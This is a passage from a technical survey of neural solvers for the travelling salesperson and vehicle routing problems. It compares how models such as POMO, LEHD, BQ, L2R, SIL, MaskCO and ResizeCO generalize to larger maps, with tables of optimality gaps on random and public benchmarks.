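The first row shows that enlarging the map makes the tours useless. The first column is closer to what happens on maps with more points, because the coordinates stay within the range seen in training and only the distances shrink. A network trained on the square of side 10 has a gap of 98.62% when tested on 40 points, the same number as in training, that are ten times closer together. This test also puts all the points in one corner of the training area, so spacing may not be the only cause. In another test with 40 points, a network trained on evenly scattered points had a gap of 1.47% on maps of the same kind and 32.17% when the points formed three clusters. Changing how the points are arranged is therefore enough to make this network fail, even if their number stays the same.

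### Architecture and training

In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020), Joshi, Cappart and colleagues trained networks on maps of 20 to 50 points and tested them on maps of up to 200. They changed one part of the design at a time and gave every network 12.8 million training samples. Most of the networks used a graph network as the encoder and a decoder like Kool's.

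Sparse graphs shrink the problem by connecting each point only to its nearest neighbours. Connecting each point to the nearest 20% of the others helped on larger maps, but using the same number of neighbours at every map size did not. With the 20% rule, a point has about 10 neighbours on a 50-point map and 40 on a 200-point map, so information crosses the map in about the same number of layers whatever the map's size.

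The way a layer combines the messages from those neighbours also affected performance, but only on maps larger than those used in training. Adding the messages produces larger totals when there are more neighbours, and networks that did this performed worse on large maps than networks whose encoder used no information about the other points. Taking the average or the maximum worked better.

Normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a steady range, caused a similar problem. Standard batch normalisation stores the average and spread of these numbers from training and applies them to new maps. On larger maps this worked worse than no normalisation, because the stored values no longer fitted. Computing them from the test maps worked better, but the vectors that summarise whole maps still became almost identical as the maps grew, so the decoder had little information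 about the overall layout.

Step-by-step decoders did much better on larger maps than decoders that score all edges at once. When networks always took the most probable next point, those trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained by supervised learning on solved examples, both at the training sizes and beyond, but they did worse with a search that keeps 128 candidate tours. Reinforcement learning with Kool's baseline produces very confident choices, so extra candidates tend to be nearly the same tour.

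None of these changes solved the problem. On 200-point maps, farthest insertion still beat the best networks the group could train on 20 to 50 points within its computing budget. It also beat a network trained on 200-point maps for about 500 hours. When the group compared training sizes, only the network trained on 100 points beat farthest insertion on 200-point maps. Training on a mix of sizes from 20 to 50 points helped within that range, but on larger maps it was no better than training on 50 points alone.

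### Improving a finished tour

Local search works on maps of any size, so a network that improves finished tours might be expected to handle larger maps better. DACT, a network of this kind, repeatedly chooses which part of the current tour to rearrange. It uses a positional encoding to represent each point's place in the tour. Liu and colleagues trained it on 50 points and tested it on 100:

| Network | Trained on 50, tested on 100 | Trained and tested on 100 |
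|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| DACT | 27.53% | 0.66% |

DACT's gap is larger than that of a tour built by always going to the nearest unvisited place. Its results also vary widely between runs on the same map, with an average standard deviation of 31 points. The positional encoding may be the cause, since the training tours had at most 50 places, but the experiment does not test this. POMO's gap also rises, to five times its value when training and test sizes match, but remains small.

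A conventional search guided by a network can do better on larger inputs. Hudson, Malencia and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Network Guided Local Search for the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, trained a network to predict the regret of each edge, meaning how much longer the best tour becomes if it must include that edge. On the five-point map, the best tour that includes A–C is the crossing tour, so the regret of A–C is 22.7%. A hand-written search then tries to remove edges with high regret. After training on 20 points, this combination had a gap of 2.6% on 100 points, against 18.8% for the best earlier learned method in their comparison. Some of the improvement comes from the search, and the network takes only the distances between points as input, not their coordinates.

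Later networks closed the gap almost completely on maps of the training size. *Learning to Search Feasible and Infeasible Regions of Routing Problems* (2023) reports a gap of 0.00% at 20, 50 and 100 points for a network that improves finished tours. Larger maps remained harder, even for solvers built for them. *FrontierCO* (2025) reports that, in fast settings on one map of 1,002 points, the best neural solver had a gap of 0.82% after 27 seconds, while the conventional solver LKH-3 had a gap of 0.70% after 0.2 seconds.

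### Short tours and shortest tours

A tour that is 2% too long is still not the shortest one, so the share of maps solved optimally can collapse while the gap stays the same. Suppose that every stretch of ten points has a 10% chance of a mistake that makes the stretch 20% longer. The average gap is then 2% at every size, but the share of maps without a mistake is 0.9^(n/10):

| Points | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
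|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Maps solved optimally | 81% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |

Vinyals and colleagues report both kinds of score for a simpler geometric task, finding the convex hull, which is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. They trained one network on 5 to 50 points:

| Points | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull exactly right | 87.0% | 69.6% | 50.3% | 22.1% | 1.3% |
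| Area covered | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Here the partial score, area coverage, does not show a real decline in accuracy. A hull has on average about 10 corners for 50 random points and 16 for 500, so if the error rate per corner stayed constant, the share of correct hulls would fall only to about 56%. Most of the mistakes involved points that lie almost on a line, and leaving out such a point barely changes the area. In an example from *Learning Geometric Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Self-attention and Domain Knowledge* (2021), a Pointer Network's hull included wrong points and still covered 99.93% of the area.

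For tours, Liu and colleagues counted how often solvers found the best known tour on 30 maps taken from real applications and geography. One of the solvers was NeuroLKH, in which a network suggests promising edges to the conventional solver LKH. Grouping its results by size, for the version trained on a mixture of 1,000-point maps and run ten times on each test map, gives:

| Points | Maps | Runs that found the best known tour | Average gap |
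|---|---|---|---|
| 1,483 to 1,979 | 7 | 46% | 0.019% |
| 2,308 to 4,966 | 13 | 69% | 0.22% |
| 5,557 to 9,976 | 10 | 31% | 0.012% |

The largest maps have the smallest gap and also the smallest share of runs that found the best tour. One map with a gap of 2.8% accounts for most of the middle group's gap, which is 0.006% without it. Two of the large maps have the same average gap of 0.015%, but NeuroLKH found the best tour in half of its runs on one and in none on the other. The type of map matters as well as its size, since most of the maps on which NeuroLKH never found the best tour are maps of countries.

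Ranking solvers by the share of maps solved optimally can also give a different order from ranking them by average gap. At 100 points, Hudson and colleagues found that a 2019 method solved more maps optimally than theirs but had a larger average gap. They designed their network to reduce the gap, using regret because it separates slightly bad edges from very bad ones, whereas a network trained to predict the edges of the optimal tour treats both as equally wrong.

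## Routing solvers designed for larger maps

The Attention Model and POMO compute one vector for each point before they start a tour, and use the same vectors for every choice. After training on 100 points, both build longer tours through 1,000 points than a rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited point. Since 2023, designers have changed the network's input at each step, how many points it can choose from and which tours it trains on. These newer solvers have gaps of about 0.6% to 5% on random maps of 1,000 points. Their gaps are larger on public maps of countries, circuits and clustered points, and some of them fail on most maps with more than 10,000 points.

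### Re-encoding the remaining points

The Attention Model's decoder ignores the visited points between the first and the latest, but the vectors it works with still reflect the whole map. On the five-point map used earlier, a solver that has gone from A to E needs the shortest path from E to A through B, C and D. A tour of a larger map could reach E by a longer route and leave exactly the same task, with the same best next point. *BQ-NCO* (Drakulic, Michel and colleagues, 2023) proves that a solver can forget the visited points between the first and the latest and still find an optimal tour. A network that receives the whole map and its partial tour has to learn from examples that those points don't matter.

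Their network, BQ, has no separate encoder. At every step it runs nine attention layers over the latest point, the starting point and the unvisited points, then scores each unvisited point. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) arrived at a similar design, LEHD (light encoder, heavy decoder), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*. It has one attention layer in the encoder and six in the decoder. They argue that fixed vectors capture the relations between points less well as the map grows, while a heavy decoder can update the vectors at every step. LEHD also leaves out normalisation, which had caused problems on larger maps in experiments by Joshi's group.

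Re-encoding also lets one solved map provide training problems of many sizes. Any stretch of an optimal tour is the shortest path between its two ends through the points in between, because a shorter one would shorten the whole tour. Both groups cut random stretches of 4 to 100 points from the optimal tours of 100-point maps. With 97 possible lengths, 100 starting points and two directions, one tour contains 19,400 stretches. The network therefore can't rely on a fixed number of points, but it never sees more than 100 in training. On a 1,000-point map, about 900 of its choices still involve more points than any training problem.

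These are the gaps that Drakulic and colleagues report on random maps, with every network trained on 100 points:

| Solver | 100 points | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model, search with 1,024 candidates | 2.51% | 6.18% | 17.98% | 29.75% |
| POMO, best of many tours | 0.13% | 1.57% | 20.18% | 40.60% |
| BQ, one tour | 0.35% | 0.54% | 1.18% | 2.29% |
| BQ, search with 16 candidates | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.55% | 1.38% |

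At the training size, POMO beats a single BQ tour. At 1,000 points, its gap is almost 18 times as large as BQ's.

Re-encoding may not be the only reason BQ and LEHD do better on larger maps. Both learn by imitating optimal tours, while the Attention Model and POMO use reinforcement learning. That difference alone probably doesn't explain the results, because Joshi's group found that imitation did worse on larger maps when the networks always took the most probable point. The random stretches could also matter, as could a shortcut in BQ's tests, where the network was given only the 250 points nearest to the latest one. BQ did less well on a harder variant in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Its gap on that variant rose from 1.27% at 100 points to 11.59% at 1,000.

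Re-encoding takes more computing time. Attention over n points compares about n² pairs, and BQ repeats this at each of n steps, so its work grows with the cube of n without the 250-point limit. The Attention Model's work grows with the square. Ten times as many points therefore require 1,000 times as much work for BQ and 100 times as much for the Attention Model. LEHD's heavy decoder also made reinforcement learning impractical, because the network would have to build complete tours before it got any reward.

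### Restricting the choice to nearby points

The next point in a good tour is usually close by, so a solver can ignore most of the map. Ba and colleagues describe two solvers built on this idea, INViT (2024) and L2R (2025). The version of INViT they tested uses the 65, 50 and 35 nearest points. L2R learns which points to keep as candidates.

A fixed number of neighbours makes a large map look like a small one. On a random map of n points in a square with sides of length 1, the k nearest points lie within a distance of about

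r = √(k / (πn))

A point's 65 nearest neighbours lie within 0.14 of it on a map of 1,000 points and within 0.014 on a map of 100,000. If the solver rescales each neighbourhood to the same size, as both INViT and L2R do, the network's input is much the same in both cases. Rescaling keeps the coordinates within the range used in training, which avoids the problem Manchanda's group met when they enlarged a whole map. The attention weights also spread over a few dozen points instead of thousands, and the work per step stays the same as the map grows.

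However, the solver no longer has information about the overall layout, and the best next point is sometimes outside the neighbourhood. Ba and colleagues warn that such methods favour choices that look good locally and can lock them into the complete tour.

### Training on the solver's own improved tours

Imitation learning needs optimal tours, which are slow to compute for large maps, and reinforcement learning on large maps needs a lot of memory. SIL (2025) avoids both problems by making its own training examples. The network builds a tour, rebuilds short stretches of it, and keeps each new stretch that is shorter than the original. It then trains on the improved tours, which helps it produce better ones for the next round.

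SIL can therefore train on maps as large as its test maps. Its published networks were trained on maps of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 points. When each network is tested at the size it was trained on, a single SIL tour has a gap of 1.95% on random maps of 1,000 points and 4.06% on random maps of 10,000. The larger gap at 10,000 points can't come from a change in size between training and testing.

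### Larger decoders

BQ and LEHD have only about 3.1 and 1.4 million parameters. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained 12 networks of the same general kind, with 1.3 to 144 million parameters. The networks had 6 to 42 layers and represented each point as a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers (the width). Each network trained once on each of the same 60 million random 100-point maps, then built one tour per test map.

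Some of the test maps were not uniformly random. In "explosion" maps, points are missing around a centre, and in "implosion" maps, points crowd around one. Each cell gives the gap at 100 points, then at 1,000:

| Layers, width | Parameters | Uniform | Explosion | Implosion | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 128 | 1.3 million | 0.46% / 2.17% | 0.50% / 3.82% | 0.90% / 3.51% | 2.74% / 6.64% |
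| 6, 512 | 21 million | 0.19% / 1.29% | 0.22% / 2.03% | 0.44% / 2.16% | 1.38% / 3.54% |
| 42, 128 | 9 million | 0.07% / 0.87% | 0.14% / 1.27% | 0.27% / 1.69% | 1.13% / 2.49% |
| 42, 512 | 144 million | 0.04% / 0.58% | 0.04% / 0.67% | 0.10% / 1.02% | 0.32% / 1.25% |

The largest network's gap stays below 1.3% on all four kinds of map when they have ten times as many points as its training maps. But enlarging the network helps less at 1,000 points than at 100. On uniform maps, going from the smallest network to the largest divides the gap by 13 at 100 points and by about 4 at 1,000.

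Extra layers help more than extra width. Doubling the parameters by adding layers roughly halves the gap at 100 points, while doubling them by adding width reduces it by only 15% to 24%. Depth seems to help networks choose a distant point when that is the right choice. When the best next point was farther away than the eight nearest neighbours, the smallest network chose it 83% of the time, the six-layer network of width 512 87%, and the 42-layer network of width 128 more than 93%. A 96-layer network with only 1.3 million parameters had a gap of 0.99% at 1,000 points, less than half the gap of the six-layer network with as many parameters.

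Part of the improvement at 1,000 points comes from changing the attention formula at test time, without retraining. The networks multiply their logits by ln n / ln 100, where n is the number of points on the map. This is close to the scaling that helped Awasthi and Gupta's sorting networks. The factor is 1 at 100 points and 1.5 at 1,000. On a 100-point map, a point whose logit is 5 higher than all the others gets 60% of the attention weight. On a 1,000-point map, the same lead would give it only 13%, but the scaling increases the lead to 7.5 and the weight to 64%.

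The correction reduced the gap at 1,000 points from 4.05% to 2.17% for the smallest network and from 1.59% to 0.87% for the 42-layer network of width 128. Nothing else changed, so softmax attention caused nearly half of each network's gap at that size. At 200 points the effect was negligible, and the smallest network got slightly worse.

On maps with more than 500 and fewer than 5,000 points from the public collection TSPLIB, the largest network had a gap of 1.94%, compared with 9.72% for LEHD. The study did not test its networks on larger maps.

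### Public maps of up to 100,000 points

In their survey, Ba and colleagues put many earlier solvers through a harder test, using 228 public maps, none with more than 100,000 points. Of these, 98 come from chip design, 81 from TSPLIB, 27 are of countries and 22 have clustered points. Each learned solver used one trained network for all the maps and always took the most probable point. A map counted as unsolved if the solver ran out of memory, took more than ten hours or produced a tour more than twice as long as the best known one.

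| Solver | Under 1,000 points (69 maps) | 1,000 to 9,999 (109 maps) | 10,000 to 100,000 (50 maps) | Solved of the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unvisited point | 25.29% | 26.66% | 25.01% | 50 |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% | 50 |
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 50 |
| BQ | 5.00% | 19.03% | 52.00% | 4 |
| LEHD | 4.85% | 20.13% | 49.35% | 11 |
| INViT | 7.93% | 12.08% | 11.52% | 42 |
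| L2R | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% | 50 |
| SIL | 8.64% | 9.83% | 11.11% | 50 |

LEHD and BQ are the best of the five learned solvers on the smallest maps and the worst on the others. From 1,000 points on, they do worse than inserting points in random order, a method that takes a fraction of a second on the middle group. The two solvers that choose only among nearby points lose much less quality as maps grow, and L2R's gap is slightly smaller on the largest maps than on the middle group. SIL's quality also changes fairly little with map size.

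Three of the survey's authors also worked on LEHD, and some of them worked on L2R, the best learned solver in the table, so these results do not come from a rival group.

LKH-3 did far better than all of them, but it ran for longer. On the largest maps it took about four hours on average to reach its best tour, while L2R took two and a half minutes. Learned solvers that ran for a long time still did worse than LKH-3. DRHG, which repeatedly removes and rebuilds parts of a tour, solved all 228 maps, with gaps of 0.10%, 1.46% and 4.46% in the three groups. On the middle group it took 48 minutes per map, compared with under 11 minutes for LKH-3.

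### How far to trust the benchmark

The averages leave out unsolved maps, so failing on a map can lower a solver's average gap. Over all sizes, BQ's average gap is 14.02%, slightly below random insertion's 14.12%, but BQ's figure covers only 164 of the 228 maps. Of the 64 missing maps, 46 are among the 50 largest. If every unsolved map counted as a gap of 100%, BQ's average would be 38% and LEHD's 32%, while L2R's would stay at 8.06%.

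The 49.35% for LEHD in the largest group is therefore an average over 11 maps and gives little information about the other 39. The published counts also combine the three kinds of failure. Some failures may be due to hardware rather than bad choices, since the weights of a single attention head over 80,000 points need 26 GB at ordinary precision, and the benchmark's graphics card has 24 GB.

The layout of the points also changes between training and testing, not just their number. The networks were trained on uniformly random maps, while the public maps have clusters, rows and empty regions. LEHD's gap is 3.1% on random maps of 1,000 points but 4.85% on public maps with fewer than 1,000 points. L2R's gap barely grows with size, from 4.5% on random maps of 1,000 points to 4.8% on random maps of 10,000, but it is roughly twice as high on the public maps.

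The five SIL networks separate the two effects best, because some of them trained on maps as large as any in the benchmark:

| SIL's training size | Under 1,000 points | 1,000 to 9,999 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 6.07% | 10.29% | 20.71% (47 of 50 solved) |
| 10,000 points | 6.11% | 9.99% | 20.85% |
| 50,000 points | 9.86% | 9.40% | 12.48% |
| 100,000 points | 8.64% | 9.83% | 11.11% |

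On the largest maps, training on 100,000 points instead of 1,000 nearly halves the gap, but a gap of 11% remains even though no test map is larger than the training maps. In the middle group, the training size makes almost no difference. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the arrangement of the points.

The benchmark requires solvers to always take the most probable point. This excludes searches that can hide a weak network, but it also makes solvers look worse than they would be in use. BQ's search with 16 candidates cut its gap on random maps of 1,000 points from 2.29% to 1.38%. With 1,000 rounds of rebuilding, SIL's gaps on the public maps fall to 0.80%, 2.58% and 4.55%. Another rule favours the learned solvers. Where a solver had several published networks, the survey reports the one that did best on the benchmark, so the main table lists 11.11% for SIL instead of 20.71%.

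### Vehicles with limited capacity

The survey also tested the solvers on 110 public CVRP maps. Only 11 of them have 1,000 or more points, so the last two columns of gaps rest on very few maps:

| Solver | Under 1,000 points (99 maps) | 1,000 to 9,999 (5 maps) | 10,000 and more (6 maps) | Solved of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unvisited point | 21.17% | 15.18% | 11.80% | 110 |
| HGS | 0.29% | 3.59% | 7.86% | 110 |
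| AILS-II | 0.57% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 110 |
| BQ | 8.87% | 20.28% | 41.52% | 109 |
| LEHD | 11.25% | 19.22% | 32.80% | 105 |
| INViT | 13.15% | 19.03% | 23.91% | 109 |
| L2R | 8.16% | 11.62% | 11.08% | 110 |
| SIL | 40.04% | 16.09% | 10.81% | 76 |

L2R and SIL are barely better than the nearest-point rule on the six largest maps. SIL does worst on the smallest maps, where it solved 65 of 99. This may be because vehicle size varies a lot between these maps. Training size is not the reason, since the SIL network trained on 1,000 points solved even fewer.

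Papers on learned solvers usually compare their results with HGS, a conventional solver that does well on small maps but has a gap of 7.86% on the largest. A learned solver can therefore beat HGS on large maps and still be far behind AILS-II, another conventional solver.

### How much of the result is local search

GFACS, another solver in the survey, combines a neural network with ant colony optimisation. The network scores the edges, and simulated "ants" build random tours that favour high-scoring edges. Edges in good tours get higher scores for the next round. Local search improves the tours in each round, and GFACS returns the best tour from the whole run.

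Ba and colleagues also ran a version that skips local search in the last round and returns the best tour from that round:

| | TSP, under 1,000 points | TSP, 1,000 to 9,999 | CVRP, under 1,000 points | CVRP, 1,000 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With final local search | 0.72%, 69 of 69 solved | 3.76%, 83 of 109 | 2.60%, 99 of 99 | 7.65%, 4 of 5 |
| Without it | 31.64%, 66 of 69 solved | 86.77%, 22 of 109 | 36.83%, 99 of 99 | 34.09%, 3 of 5 |

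Without the final local search, GFACS does worse on both problems than always going to the nearest unvisited point. It solved no map with 10,000 points or more, with or without local search. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of local search, because the version without it also discards the best tours from earlier rounds. Even so, the network and the ants alone guide the search poorly on these maps, and most of the quality of the tours comes from the hand-written local search.

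### Which mistakes grow

The gap does not show what a network gets wrong. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, counted two mistakes that an optimal tour never contains. One is a pair of edges that cross, which a 2-opt move could always shorten. The other is visiting the corners of the convex hull out of order. They trained on uniform maps of 100 points and let each network build one tour per test map. In this table, each cell gives the figure for uniform maps of 100 points, then of 1,000:

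| Solver | Gap | Crossings per tour | Tours that break the hull order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD | 0.57% / 3.21% | 0.03 / 4.24 | 0.6% / 48% |
| POMO | 0.85% / 51.84% | 0.06 / 155.64 | 0.1% / 32% |
| Attention Model | 4.35% / 34.82% | 0.20 / 11.93 | 0.03% / 7% |

A tour of 1,000 points has ten times as many edges as a tour of 100, so some increase in crossings is inevitable. But LEHD makes about 140 times as many, or about 14 times as many per edge. Its error rate at hull corners also appears to rise. A uniform map has about 12 hull corners at 100 points and about 18 at 1,000, and if mistakes at the corners were independent, LEHD's error rate per corner would have to rise from 0.05% to about 3.6%. LEHD therefore makes more errors per choice on larger maps, as well as more choices.

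A tour with few crossings can still be long. The Attention Model makes only 12 crossings on a 1,000-point map and usually visits the hull points in order, but its tours are 35% too long. On CVRP maps, LEHD's gap hardly changes between 100 points (4.18%) and 1,000 points (4.02%), but the share of its routes that break the hull order grows from 2% to 21%.

### What the networks use to choose

LEHD's decoder seems to plan a few steps ahead. At each step, the most recently visited point attends strongly to the next point in the tour and to several after it. Askari and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to read LEHD's later choices from its internal vectors. At 100 points, the classifiers predicted the choice two steps ahead 86% of the time and the choice four steps ahead 33% of the time. At 500 points, the figures were 78% and 28%, so LEHD seems to plan slightly less far ahead on larger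 maps. For the Attention Model and POMO, accuracy dropped sharply after the first step, especially on larger maps.

To check whether LEHD uses this information, the group took the point that LEHD ranked second as the next stop and altered the vectors of the points that would follow it. This shifted LEHD's output towards the second-ranked point. Neither random changes of the same size nor changes to points much later in the route had this effect.

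LEHD also uses the starting point to decide which direction to travel. Replacing that point's vector with the vector of a point in nearly the opposite direction tended to make LEHD visit the remaining points in reverse order, but it hardly changed POMO's order. POMO sweeps clockwise around the map, moving back and forth between the outer and inner points, while the Attention Model sweeps anticlockwise. These patterns work on uniform maps of the training size, but they become more pronounced and less useful as maps grow.

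The patterns in a solver's tours depend on its training maps. After training on clustered maps, POMO still went back and forth, but within each cluster before moving to the next. Its gap on uniform maps of 1,000 points fell from 52% to 37%. LEHD improved proportionally more. At 1,000 points, the cluster-trained version was better on all seven kinds of map, with a gap of 1.76% instead of 3.21% on uniform maps and 2.76% instead of 9.58% on clustered ones. On uniform maps of 100 points it was slightly worse, at 0.85% instead of 0.57%. Training on clusters may have helped on large maps because both contain closely spaced points. Crossings on uniform maps of 1,000 points fell by half, to two per tour, but a third of the tours still broke the hull order.

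## Diffusion solvers retrained on large maps

Solvers that build a tour point by point make more mistakes per choice as maps grow. Heatmap solvers instead score all possible edges together, and diffusion solvers are heatmap solvers that refine these scores over several rounds. The best diffusion solver now finds almost perfect tours on maps of the size it was trained on, but its tours can be several times the optimal length on much larger maps. ResizeCO, a system published in October 2026, finds good tours through 10,000 points by continuing a diffusion solver's training on unsolved maps of that size.

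### From a heatmap to a tour

A heatmap is the table of these edge scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The usual way to turn it into a tour is greedy decoding, which goes through the edges from highest to lowest score and accepts each one unless it would give a point a third edge or close a loop that leaves out some points.

Suppose that the scores on the five-point map are 0.9 for A–B, 0.85 for A–E, 0.8 for B–C, 0.6 for C–E, and 0.5 for both C–D and D–E. The procedure accepts the first three edges. It skips C–E, which would close a loop that leaves out D, and then accepts C–D and D–E, which completes the shortest tour. Now suppose that B–E has a misleading score of 0.95. The procedure accepts B–E first, cannot remove it later, and ends with the tour A–B–E–C–D–A, which has length 21.2 instead of 15.7.

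Lin, Mei and Zhang (2026) point out in *HeatACO* that heatmaps often give high scores to more than two edges at the same point, because the network's training doesn't force the scores to fit together into one tour. Local search then has to repair the result.

### Noise and masks

*DIFUSCO* (Sun and Yang, 2023) represents a tour as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit for each possible edge. The five-point map has ten possible edges, and its shortest tour is 1001100101 when they are listed in the order AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE, DE. Training flips some digits at random and teaches a graph network to recover the original row from the corrupted row and the map. To solve a new map, the network starts from random digits and corrects them in, for example, 50 steps. A network that scores all edges in one pass tends to blend two equally good tours, while a network that works in steps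 can choose one of them. With training on solved maps of each size and tree search after the network, the gaps were 0.46% at 500 points, 1.17% at 1,000 and 2.58% at 10,000.

T2T, also from 2023, added a test-time search that uses tour length to guide denoising. Its successor, Fast T2T, needed far fewer denoising steps.

*MaskCO* (Chen, Li and Yan, 2026) replaces the random flips with masking. It hides a random share of the edges in an optimal tour, and a transformer learns to predict the missing ones from those that remain. A tour of 100 points has about 10³⁰ subsets of edges, so each solved map provides a practically unlimited number of training examples. On a new map, the network first builds a whole tour. It then repeatedly keeps a random 10% or 20% of the edges, rebuilds the rest and saves the shortest tour so far. On maps of 500 points, 320 passes through the network left a gap of 0.052%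 when all were used to build one tour, and 0.0020% when they were used for rebuilding.

These results hold only near the training size. Each cell gives MaskCO's gap after 2,560 passes:

| Training size | 100 points | 500 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000% | 2.49% | 4.71% |
| 500 | 0.52% | 0.0007% | 0.070% |
| 1,000 | 0.44% | 0.0005% | 0.0027% |

Doubling the number of points increases the gap only slightly in absolute terms, but a tenfold increase in points raises it from nearly zero to almost 5%. In *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026) applied the network trained on 100-point maps to maps of 10,000 points, and its tours were more than four times as long as the best known ones.

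### Attention to nearby points

Part of the failure comes from the attention weights. Davidovitch and colleagues trained a plain transformer on 100-point maps and measured how much weight each point gives to others at different distances. The model favours near neighbours at 100 points, but this preference disappears at 1,000. Attention dispersion alone would shrink the weights of near and far points by the same factor, so the scores used to compute the weights must have changed too, perhaps because dispersion in early layers affects later ones.

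Their replacement is a graph transformer. Before each attention layer, a small graph network gathers information from each point's nearest neighbours, and the attention layer computes its queries and keys from the result. The number of neighbours is a tenth of the number of points, with a minimum of 20. Joshi's group had also found that using a fixed share of the points as neighbours works better on larger maps than using a fixed number. The graph network gives a neighbour at distance d a weight of 1/(1 + d). On a 1,000-point map, the 100 nearest neighbours lie within about 0.18, so their weights all fall between 0.85 and 1, and limiting the network to nearby points probably matters more than weighting them by distance.

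The graph transformer has the same preference for near points at 100 points as the plain one, and it keeps that preference at 1,000.

### Retraining without known solutions

Supervised training at 10,000 points would need thousands of solved maps. For CVRP, HGS ran for four hours on each 10,000-point test map, and 20,000 training maps at that rate would take one processor core nine years. ResizeCO instead starts from a masked diffusion network trained on small solved maps and continues with reinforcement learning on large unsolved ones. Each training step works like this:

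1. The network computes a heatmap for an unsolved map of the target size.
2. A sampling procedure draws a group of 8 to 64 tours from the heatmap, each from a different starting point.
3. A short run of 2-opt improves each tour.
4. The update compares each tour with the group's average, as in POMO.

The sampling procedure walks from point to point. If hᵢⱼ is the score of the edge from i to j, the chance of going from i to j is

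P(i → j) = hᵢⱼ / Σᵤ hᵢᵤ

where u runs over the unvisited points. The probability of a whole tour is the product of these chances, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(tour) = Σ log P(i → j), over all steps of the tour

This example uses invented scores to calculate the probability of the tour A–E–D–C–B–A. From A, the scores are 0.45 for B, 0.05 for C, 0.05 for D and 0.45 for E, so the chance of going to E is 45%. From E, the scores of the unvisited points are 0.05 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.40 for D, which total 0.55, so the chance of going to D is 0.40/0.55, or 73%. From D, the scores are 0.05 for B and 0.45 for C, so the chance of going to C is 0.45/0.50, or 90%. The last two steps, to B and back to A, are forced, so the tour's probability is 0.45 × 0.73 × 0.90, or about 29%.

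The reward R of a tour is its length after 2-opt, with a minus sign. Its advantage compares it with the other tours in the group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four tours have lengths of 23.2, 23.4, 23.6 and 23.8, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. POMO does not divide by the standard deviation. For G tours through N points, the loss is

loss = −(1/(N·G)) · Σ A · log p(tour) + β · KL

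KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the current heatmap, row by row, with the frozen starting network's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. This penalty keeps the network from losing what it learned on the small maps. Davidovitch's group set β to 0.005 for most runs and to zero for the runs at 10,000 points, which removed the penalty from those runs.

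Measuring the length after 2-opt avoids penalizing the network for mistakes that local search will fix anyway. On the five-point map, for example, the crossing tour earns the same reward as the shortest one. But if 2-opt runs for too long, all the tours in a group become about equally good and the advantages carry no information, so the researchers capped it at 100 steps, or 10 for the largest CVRP maps.

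Whether the network learned depended on how tours were sampled. When they were sampled by greedy decoding, which ranks all edges of the map together, but their probabilities were computed with the formula for sampling by walking, the network became worse than at the start. Using greedy decoding's own exact probability stopped the decline but brought no improvement. Only sampling by walking improved the network steadily. The authors attribute this to greedy decoding comparing edges from unrelated parts of the map, whereas walking compares the edges at one point, as the supervised training did.

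### Results up to 10,000 points

At test time, ResizeCO also uses a stronger local search than 2-opt. This search exchanges up to five edges at once and explores many possible exchanges in parallel on a GPU.

In this table for TSP, the first number in each heading is the size of the solved training maps and the second is the size of the test maps. Times are for the whole test set, which has 128 maps in the first two columns and 16 in the last:

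| Solver | 100 → 500 | 500 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResizeCO, one tour per map | 0.33%, 2.6 s | 0.21%, 5.9 s | 2.05%, 34 s |
| MaskCO, short run | 3.99%, 1 s | 0.66%, 23 s | 5.26%, 3.4 min |
| MaskCO, ten times as many passes | 3.18%, 10 s | 0.14%, 3.8 min | 4.75%, 34 min |
| DIFUSCO | 3.27%, 2.2 min | 2.27%, 9.6 min | 3.18%, 30 min |
| SIT | 0.95%, 28 s | 1.18%, 1.3 min | 3.04%, 2.1 min |
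| LKH-3, shortest run | 0.12%, 8.6 s | 0.14%, 23 s | 0.09%, 5.6 min |

ResizeCO is the best learned solver at short run times. LKH-3 takes longer but finds shorter tours in all three columns, using one processor core while the learned solvers use a graphics card. Extra time closes the difference at 1,000 points, where the best of 32 ResizeCO tours has a gap of 0.096% after a minute, but not at 10,000 points, where the best of 32 has a gap of 1.83% after 8.8 minutes. LKH-3 reaches a gap of 0.09% at that size in less time.

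On CVRP the test sets have 128, 64 and 128 maps:

| Solver | 100 → 500 | 500 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResizeCO, one solution per map | 3.18%, 14 s | 2.76%, 13 s | −0.10%, 50 min |
| MaskCO, short run | 5.90%, 11 s | 3.98%, 11 s | 7.97%, 1 h |
| MaskCO, ten times as many passes | 5.25%, 1.6 min | 3.98%, 1.6 min | 2.36%, 10.6 h |
| HGS, short run | 2.96%, 52 s | 2.44%, 2.4 min | 0.85%, 2.2 h |

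The negative gap means ResizeCO's routes are slightly shorter than those HGS found in four hours per map. ResizeCO's routes may still be far from the best possible ones, because HGS is much weaker than AILS-II on maps of this size and the comparison does not include AILS-II.

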